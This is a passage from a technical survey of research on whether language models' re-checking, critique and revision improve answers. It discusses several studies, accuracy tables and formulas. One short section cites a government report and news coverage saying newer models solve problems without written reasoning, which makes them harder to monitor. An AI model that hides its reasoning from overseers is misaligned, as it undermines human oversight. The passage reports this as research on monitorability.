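Re-checking can also lead a model away from a right answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how many tokens two mid-sized reasoning models used on each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. They appended "Wait" if a model began to finish early, and made it answer when it reached the limit. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, s1-32B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.8%.

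The researchers then read 80 randomly chosen cases in which R1-32B had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. The first group shows the opposite of confirmation bias, and GPT-3.5's response to the yogurt problem would belong in it.

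The 80 cases show how a model loses right answers but not how often, because Zhou and colleagues selected only cases where this happened. Their figures on frequency are hard to rely on. A fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60, which is impossible if the model answered each problem once at each length, as they describe. They also report 31 changes from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens but 61 between 8,000 and 16,000, which is part of the same range.

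Appending "Wait" may itself have suggested to the models that something was wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked this with 312 chains that ran past 8,000 tokens without any prompting, and accuracy again fell as the chains got longer. But models write more about harder problems, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. In Kang and colleagues' data, where nobody forced the models to continue, accuracy fell after the first answer in only three of 40 combinations of model and problem set. When models continue on their own, they seem to correct wrong answers slightly more often than they abandon right ones.

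### Reassurance, evidence and suspicion

Some re-checking leaves the answer unchanged. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied passages that only affirm what the model has already written, often after correct steps.

In one of their examples, a model has to count the ways of shelving three maths books and five English books so that each subject stays together. While double-checking, it calculates that 6 × 3! × 5! is 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, so repeating it can't reveal the error, which is that 4,320 counts the arrangements in which only the maths books have to stay together. The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440.

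Liu and colleagues found that models gave "Wait" a lower probability before self-affirming reflections than before other reflections, so they blocked the word whenever its probability was low. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and left their accuracy almost unchanged. The method also blocks "Wait" before some useful reflections, but the models could still begin those with other words.

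Blocking doubt altogether hurts performance much more. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, trained models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express any doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B then solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, down from 24. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can do without the checks it was unlikely to make anyway but needs the others.

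Kim and colleagues also studied what triggers a correction. A reactive correction follows visible evidence of an error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. A proactive correction occurs when the model re-checks an earlier step without such evidence. They used GPT-5 to find reasoning chains that went wrong and then recovered. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of these recoveries were proactive and the rest were reactive. Models without reasoning training rarely recovered, and nearly all of their recoveries were reactive.

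The suspicions were usually mistaken. On average, only 24.4% arose in chains that had gone wrong. This share was lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 37.3% to 23.9% for the DeepSeek models and from 20.5% to 15.8% for the Qwen3 models. A more accurate model has fewer errors to suspect, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that larger models judge their work less well.

A false alarm does little harm if the model checks its answer and keeps it, and a model that doubts its answer can find errors that produce no contradiction. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt on failed reasoning chains from two Qwen3 models without reasoning training. They cut each chain at various points and let the model continue, with or without an added sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With the added doubt, the models corrected about 15% of the failed chains,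 more than they did without it. The advantage was largest when the chain was cut near its end, where continuing without the sentence almost never worked. Because every chain had already failed, the experiment can't show how often expressing doubt turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The recoveries prompted by suspicion are evidence against a strong form of confirmation bias, because a model that looked only for support for its answer would not question steps that seemed fine. But the self-affirming passages show that a model may write a sentence that sounds like doubt and then only repeat itself. Counting phrases like "Wait" or "let me check" is therefore a poor way to measure how critically a model examines its answer.

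### The answer a model favours before it reasons

All of these studies begin with something the model has written, but a model may favour an answer before it writes anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this with multiple-choice questions and three small models without reasoning training. Before any reasoning, they recorded the probability $P_i$ that the model gave to each of the $n$ options. They treated these probabilities as the model's belief, and measured its strength by the normalised entropy:

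$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \ln P_i$$

The entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one option, and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly. With five options, a model that gives one of them 90% and the others 2.5% each has an entropy of 0.29. Low entropy means a strong belief, whether or not it is right.

The model then wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. Wan and colleagues analysed these two stages separately. They had four stronger models judge which answer each piece of reasoning supported, and took the majority judgement.

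The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. When its initial belief was strong, Mistral wrote shorter and more conclusive reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options, and more often supported the answer it had initially favoured. Its final answer also seemed to depend less on how relevant, explicit and complete the reasoning was as the initial belief grew stronger.

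This could explain why reasoning helps some models more than others. Mistral had stronger beliefs than the other two models on almost every set of questions, and on CommonsenseQA its accuracy fell from 71.1% without reasoning to 69.0% with it. OLMo2-7B had weaker beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.6%. But OLMo2-7B also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

In another test, Wan and colleagues had one model answer questions after reading another model's reasoning. They chose questions on which the reasoning contradicted the reading model's initial belief but contained enough information to support its conclusion. Models with weak initial beliefs followed the reasoning 57% to 83% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for models with strong ones.

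An unbiased model would also show some of these patterns, which Wan and colleagues regard as strong evidence of confirmation bias. Under Bayes' rule, a more confident model should need more evidence to change its mind. If its confident answers are usually right, its reasoning should usually support them. To demonstrate a bias, the researchers would need to show that reasoning changes strong beliefs less than their accuracy justifies. Kumaran and colleagues could show this because they stated how reliable their adviser was.

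The shorter reasoning is more suggestive. A model that gives fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives has probably considered them less, much as Koriat and colleagues' volunteers tended to think of supporting reasons unless told to do otherwise. But this is a correlation, and easy questions could produce both strong beliefs and short explanations. Wan and colleagues studied only one round of reasoning, so their results don't show whether a reasoning model that re-checks its answer several times would gradually overcome its initial preference.

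### Newer models and unwritten checks

Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may re-check their answers differently. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on the more recent MiniMax-M2 and found that its self-monitoring was more effective.

It is also harder to learn about checking in newer models from the text they write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on the tests,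 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that can do this much without writing may also test and discard answers before the first one appears in its chain of thought. Kang and colleagues' method would miss those corrections and treat the corrected answer as the model's first try. It would also count a written "double-check" as a reflection even if the model had already settled on its answer.

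## Whether critique and revision make final answers more accurate

Reasoning models gain a few points of accuracy by re-checking an answer within a chain of thought. A separate round of critique and revision takes at least one more call to the model, and usually two, so it is worthwhile only if it improves on the first answer by more than other uses of those calls would. That depends mostly on whether the model gets outside information about which answers are wrong, and on how easy the answers are to check.

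### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key on three sets of questions for which earlier researchers had reported gains: grade-school maths problems, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
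|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Critique and revision raised scores only when the answer key was used, in which case every score rose. The largest gain, GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, was little more than guessing would have produced. The questions have five options, so a program that eliminated each rejected option and guessed among the rest would correct half of the wrong answers within two retries. That would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%. GPT-4 reached 85.5% with critique, compared with the 91.0% it would have reached with guessing.

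The fall in GPT-3.5's accuracy to 38.1% without the answer key had a lot to do with the wording of the critique prompt. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When asked to find problems with this answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

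Liu and colleagues argue that self-correction does work if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If $\alpha$ is the chance that the model judges its answer to be right at a temperature of 1, the chance at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the model rejects its answer 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 6% of the time at 0.5, and the rate approaches zero as the temperature does. Lowering the temperature therefore protects right answers from chance rejections, but it also protects any wrong answer that the model is more likely to accept than reject.

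The gains were tiny. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% when its critique gave the verdict before the reasons, and to 76.49% when the reasons came first. On 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven extra right answers, respectively. When the first answer came without any reasoning, a critique that gave reasons first raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. The model scored the same 75.92% on its first attempt when it reasoned before answering, so the critique seems to have helped no more than an ordinary chain of thought would.

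Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 at a temperature of zero. Their prompt told the models that the answer could be correct or incorrect, but accuracy still fell. Neutral wording can prevent a large drop in accuracy like the one on CommonSenseQA, but these results give little reason to expect an improvement.

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the right one to begin with. They argue that a good prompt should already draw out the model's best answer. A request for critique adds no facts about the problem, but it may still push the model towards a different answer. Liu and colleagues reply that models sometimes give wrong answers despite having the knowledge to give right ones, so a second look could recover the right answer. Tsui's findings support this view, since models corrected many planted errors once something prompted them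 to. But a second look helps only if the model can tell which answers need changing, and that ability varies with the task.

### Large gains on one kind of task

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought revision was more likely to help. One was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions, from which they used 200 text-only multiple-choice ones. They tested five models, all at a temperature of zero. The table shows accuracy before and after revision, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro share the last row because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the experiment; the HLE result is from 2.5 Pro.

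| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0* | 17.0 → 25.7* | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 39.0 → 42.8* | 13.5 → 20.0* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 16.5 → 23.5* |
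| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100* | 80.9 → 82.3* | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The satisfiability results are by far the strongest. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 177 right answers out of 234. It kept all of them and repaired 42 of the other 57, for a harm rate of zero and a repair rate of 74%. Gemini 3 Pro repaired all seven of its errors. Mistral Large had the highest harm rate, at about 6%, but still repaired half of its wrong answers.

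On HLE, Haiku's accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but it kept only 5 of its 22 right answers and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones. If Haiku had ignored its first answer and started again, its second answer would have been right about equally often whether the first was right or wrong. In fact, the second answer was right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% of the time after a wrong one, which isn't far from that. Stav and colleagues count this as revision, but for Haiku on these questions it was close to a second guess.

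DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made reliable accuracy gains on HLE, although their answers changed nearly as much. DeepSeek kept 37% of its initially correct answers and Flash Lite kept 48%. Their accuracy could rise only because they had so few correct answers to lose.

Revision also had mixed effects in word games. In Wordle, Flash Lite's average score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, where 1 means guessing the word on the first turn. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues after reviewing them, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.890 to 2.068.

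### Which tasks gained

Stav and colleagues compared the 23 kinds of task in BBEH to find out what distinguishes those that improve with revision. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer without outside information, and for how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from revision correlated 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning. It barely correlated with the models' initial accuracy (0.05), so the gains don't simply reflect how much room there was to improve.

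Movie recommendation, the second-lowest task for verifiability and the lowest for reasoning, lost 4.3 points. Arithmetic with times and dates, which rated 66 for verifiability, gained 12.7. The pattern has many exceptions. Matching brackets was the easiest task to verify but gained only 3.1 points. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where, gained the most (16.2), although their verifiability rating was only 36. For Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large, verifiability did not reliably correlate with the gain.

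The prompts could also explain much of this. On the short-answer part of BBEH, the first prompt asked for the exact string or number, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step, as it did on the multiple-choice part. Writing out the working should help most on tasks that require a lot of reasoning, so one would expect the correlation with reasoning even if the critiques were useless. This objection weakens the verifiability result less, because verifiability correlated only weakly with the reasoning ratings (0.19). But writing out the working also makes several easily verified tasks easier, such as counting objects and arithmetic with times.

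This objection does not apply to HLE, because its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The satisfiability prompts differed more subtly, in that the first told the model to analyse the formula and give a solution, while the second told it to go through the conditions one by one.

None of the experiments compared revision with resampling. On HLE, fresh attempts might have done as well as revisions, since Haiku's revisions already resembled fresh attempts there.

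### When checking is easier than solving

Satisfiability is the textbook case of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. One of the examples has 19 variables and 40 conditions, which gives 524,288 ways of setting the variables to true or false, and a solver may have to search many of them. To check a proposed solution, the model only has to look up a few values for each condition, and any condition that fails also shows where the error is. A model that can't reliably find a solution may still be able to check one.

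Even here, the advantage depends on the form of the question. Stav and colleagues used only formulas that have a solution, and told the models so. If some formulas had no solution, a model that answered "no solution exists" would have no list of values to check, and confirming that answer could be as hard as finding it.

Checking is unlikely to correct an answer about an obscure fact, such as a city's latitude, because the model will probably misremember it the same way twice. Checking can also miss an error when the model has misread the question or used a method it wrongly treats as valid, because it can repeat every step and find no mistake.

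Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are generally better at judging answers than at producing them. Each model wrote several answers to a question. The researchers scored one of these at random, then had the model choose the best answer and scored its choice. If $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the average score of the random answers and $S_{\text{disc}}$ the average score of the chosen ones, the advantage of judging is

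$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

Models chose among their own answers to maths problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, this gave no reliable advantage over picking an answer at random. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 77.7% with random picks to 78.8% with its own choices, while the small Llama 2 7B's accuracy on trivia fell from 37.1% to 20.2%.

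However, the design leaves little room for an advantage. A model's choice among its answers matters only on questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so a model that judges its answers fairly well could still show only a small overall gain. Nor does a statistically insignificant result mean that the advantage is zero. Llama 3 70B's differences were small but positive on all four tasks.

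These models are also old. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, made a similar comparison using three newer reasoning models on 50 HLE questions, which weren't limited to multiple choice. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 62.0% right with a single attempt and 74.7% when it chose among several of its own solutions. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 45.3% to 53.3%, but Gemma 4 31B fell from 42.7% to 37.3%. The models were told to work through the problem before choosing, so part of the benefit may come from solving it again. Still, DeepSeek's gain of 12.7 points suggests that some recent models can judge their own answers to hard questions considerably better than the earlier results implied.

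Choosing among several answers is also easier than criticising one, because disagreements between answers provide clues that a single answer lacks. If two solutions disagree, at least one is wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the error.

### Refining an answer or trying again

Critique is usually compared with majority voting, which was hard to beat from the start. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of voting with debate, a majority vote over three independently generated answers scored 82.5%, nearly as high as the 83.2% from a debate that used six answers.

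Adding more votes doesn't help on a question where the model's most common answer is wrong, but a good critique might. Suppose a model answers a particular yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of nine independent attempts will then be right about 73% of the time. If the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, so voting is less accurate than a single attempt.

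*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods. The procedure starts with eight independent solutions to a maths problem. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites each solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then decides between the eight final answers. The next table shows average accuracy over five sets of maths problems.

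| Model | Vote over 8 solutions | Vote after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

Both columns use eight starting solutions, but refinement makes 104 calls to the model per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote. If generating eight solutions takes about eight times as much computation as generating one, then refinement used roughly six times as much computation as voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and over 30 times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B, based on the reported totals. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give voting as much computation as refinement.

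In another version of the experiment, the model rewrote its solutions in every round without the critique step. For the two Qwen models, this version gave about two-thirds of the gain, and critiques added the remaining third. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% with a plain vote to 55.6% with rewriting alone and 58.0% with critiques. Rewriting may have helped this much partly because it fixed solutions that the small model had left unfinished or written in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

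Individual corrections were unreliable. For some models and rounds, they turned more right answers wrong than the reverse, though the final vote hid much of this loss in accuracy. In a worked example about the angles of a triangle, five of the eight solutions ended with the right answer, 28 degrees. Another was right after the second and third rounds but changed to 112 degrees in the fourth, and the critique didn't identify the error.

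In another of the eight, the model had already answered 28 degrees before it criticised its reasoning in the second round. The paper presents this as a success for critique because the model then found a valid argument. But as with the gift bags, the model reached a correct result after a mistaken critique, which here proposed that 124 + *x* + 90 = 180 and so made the angle negative.

### The same comparison at equal cost

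*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) later gave the two approaches equal computing budgets. In its new method, the model revises a solution without randomness until a revision leaves it unchanged. Another revision with the same prompt would change nothing, so the method uses the remaining computation for a fresh attempt. The final answer is again chosen by majority vote.

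At the largest budget, the new method and plain voting were equally accurate on three of five sets of maths problems, and voting was more accurate on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Every other method that revised solutions was less accurate than the new method. Revision improved the accuracy of individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but 49% of first revisions changed nothing. Revision also used budget that could have gone to more votes, and the new method collected about a sixth as many votes as plain voting.

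Revision does save time, because the model can confirm a long unchanged passage in a few steps but has to write a new solution piece by piece. On a sample of problems from one set, the new method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting at the same accuracy. This speedup is useful, but it isn't evidence that critique finds errors.

Meng and Zhang's results for newer models are less clear. They ran *Self-Refine* for one round, and then for as many rounds as a fixed cost per question allowed. They also tested voting at that fixed cost. In another method they tested, the model reads several of its own solutions and writes a new one, without a separate critique. These are the results on the 50 HLE questions, averaged over three runs.

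| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| One round of critique | 44.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| Many rounds of critique | 54.0% | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| New answer from several solutions | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |

One round of critique lowered accuracy for two of the three models here, and for all three on a set of 50 programming problems. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 86.7% to 79.3% on the programming problems after one round, and to 73.3% after many rounds. Prompting the models to look for errors, gaps and unjustified leaps may have encouraged them to find fault with good solutions. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

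Gemma is the exception, as many rounds of critique raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 54.0% on HLE, well above voting with the same compute, and from 81.3% to 90.0% on the programming problems. In this version, each revision could draw on every earlier attempt and critique, so by the later rounds the model was in effect comparing several solutions. Some of Gemma's gain may come from that comparison. Having Gemma read several independent solutions and write a new one helped more than critique on HLE and equally on the programming problems.

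Meng and Zhang's system adds a sceptical critic to this kind of comparison. A coordinating copy of the model requests new attempts and comparisons, then proposes a final answer, which a fresh copy tries to refute. The system scored 60.7%, 50.0% and 75.3% on HLE for the three models in the table's order. Comparing solutions without the coordinator or critic had given Gemma the same 60.7% and GPT-OSS-120B a slightly higher score. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash scored clearly higher with the full system, by 6.0 points, and the critic is one of several possible reasons.

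*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) found that having Qwen3-8B review its answers once barely changed its average score, which went from 50.0 to 50.1. On one set of items, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. Voting over 64 samples raised the average to 52.2 but took much more compute.

### What perfect error detection would add

*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much more accurate final answers would be if error detection improved and nothing else did. In its method, a model answers a question and checks its answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it discards it and starts again. The model writes the first answer unaided, but when it checks that answer or starts again, it can read notes about similar mistakes, which a stronger model prepared in advance from questions with known answers.

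One study ran a critique-and-revision method once with the model's own verdicts and once with verdicts from the answer key. Using the answer key instead of the model's verdicts raised average accuracy over nine question sets from 69.9% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5, from 68.1% to 75.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 64.8% to 71.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Perfect error detection therefore added about seven percentage points for each of these older models, partly because it never sent a correct answer back for revision.

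*Self-Refine*, which uses no such notes, did badly in the same tests. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.2% when it reasoned and answered after a few worked examples, and 52.6% after three rounds of *Self-Refine*. The new method did better, but this isn't a success for intrinsic critique, because Llama did just as well when it saw the notes before its first answer and answered only once. Li and colleagues found that it averaged 68.2% that way, and 68.1% when it answered without the notes, then checked and started again with them.

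When a program can check answers, the model doesn't need to detect its own errors. A few lines of code can test a solution to a satisfiability problem, so a user could collect several solutions from the model and keep one that works. Programming problems often come with tests, but in Meng and Zhang's experiment the models never ran their code before the final scoring, so the critics had to find bugs by reading. Any gains from running tests would come from external feedback, even if the model wrote the revisions itself.

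### Repeating the same mistake

A model that is told its answer is wrong doesn't always fix the error. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested this with an open-ended task, asking eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

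In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four questions. Three language models judged whether each question had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, was clear, needed only simple maths, and wasn't a copy or slight variation of an existing test question. The model then explained what was wrong with each failed question, wrote itself advice, and tried again. Scores couldn't fall because the model retried only the failed questions.

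The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1% on the second attempt. But among the second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed for the same kind of reason as before. An estimated 74.7% would have done so by chance, since a few kinds of failure, such as copying, were very common. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It incorrectly reasoned that the riddle wasn't part of the test, and chose it again after reflecting.

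Comparing second attempts with first attempts suggests that reflection helped models more with finding questions than with inventing them. In the half of the sessions where models had to invent questions, 17.2% of first attempts were valid. After reflection, models succeeded on the second attempt after about 13% of failures, so a second attempt was no more likely to succeed than a first. In the other half, models had to find existing trick questions that weren't in the test. They succeeded on 28.9% of first attempts and, after reflection, on the second attempt after about 44% of failures. Knowing that a particular riddle had failed may have been more useful in this task, because the model could rule it out and look for another.

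The researchers also had the models replace failed questions without reflection. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, though advice written as an explanation worked somewhat better. Models marketed for reasoning had no advantage. The scores are a bit uncertain because people who checked a fifth of the questions agreed only moderately with the three judges.

### Training a model to correct itself

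Because prompting gives uneven results, some developers have tried to train models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, using a set of competition-style maths problems. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems, not repair and harm rates.

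| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

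Without training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10% of its wrong ones. Fine-tuning mostly taught it not to change its answers. In the last row, it never changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, so the second attempt had no effect on accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons for this. One is that a model can score well in training by giving the best first answer it can and then barely changing it. The other is that the errors in the training examples differ from those the model makes later. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from its original version, but worse at correcting its own new ones. The gap between planted and natural errors in Tsui's work also suggests that practice on other mistakes may not prepare a model to correct the ones it currently makes.

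Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model always practises on its own current answers, which deals with the mismatch. Training then has two stages:

1. The model earns rewards for right second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
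2. The model earns rewards for both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. The bonus discourages it from going back to repeating itself.

The answer key supplies the rewards during training, but the trained model works without it. In one example, the model has to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24, and correctly answers 3.

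Before SCoRe training, revising lowered the model's accuracy on maths problems by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised accuracy by about 4.4 points. The effect of revision therefore improved by 15.6 points, mostly because revising no longer made answers worse overall. On programming problems, the effect improved by 9.1 points. Kumar and colleagues also found that, after this training, spending part of the budget on revision worked better than spending all of it on new samples. The later maths comparison found the opposite for models without such training, although the two experiments used different models and problems.

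SCoRe needs problems with a known final answer, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. This is a limitation for proofs, where the reasoning itself must be correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write and check proofs. The developers first trained a verifier, a language model that looks for flaws in a proof. A verifier can learn to report flaws that don't exist, much as GPT-3.5 objected to a correct sentence in the gift-bag problem, so they added meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported flaws are real.

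The developers then reward the proof-writing model for the quality of its proofs and for finding and fixing problems before it submits them. As the proofs improve, they become harder to check, so the developers spend more computation on verification, use the results to label difficult new proofs without human help, and train the verifier on those labels. Improvements in writing and checking can reinforce each other, and critique is trained directly instead of depending on a prompt.

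A trained verifier is a language model reading a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. If it shares a misconception with the model that wrote the proof, it may approve the same mistake, and its labels could then pass the mistake on to the next verifier. A formal proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it is a conventional program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Using one to guide revisions therefore gives the model external feedback. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the problem the user meant to ask.
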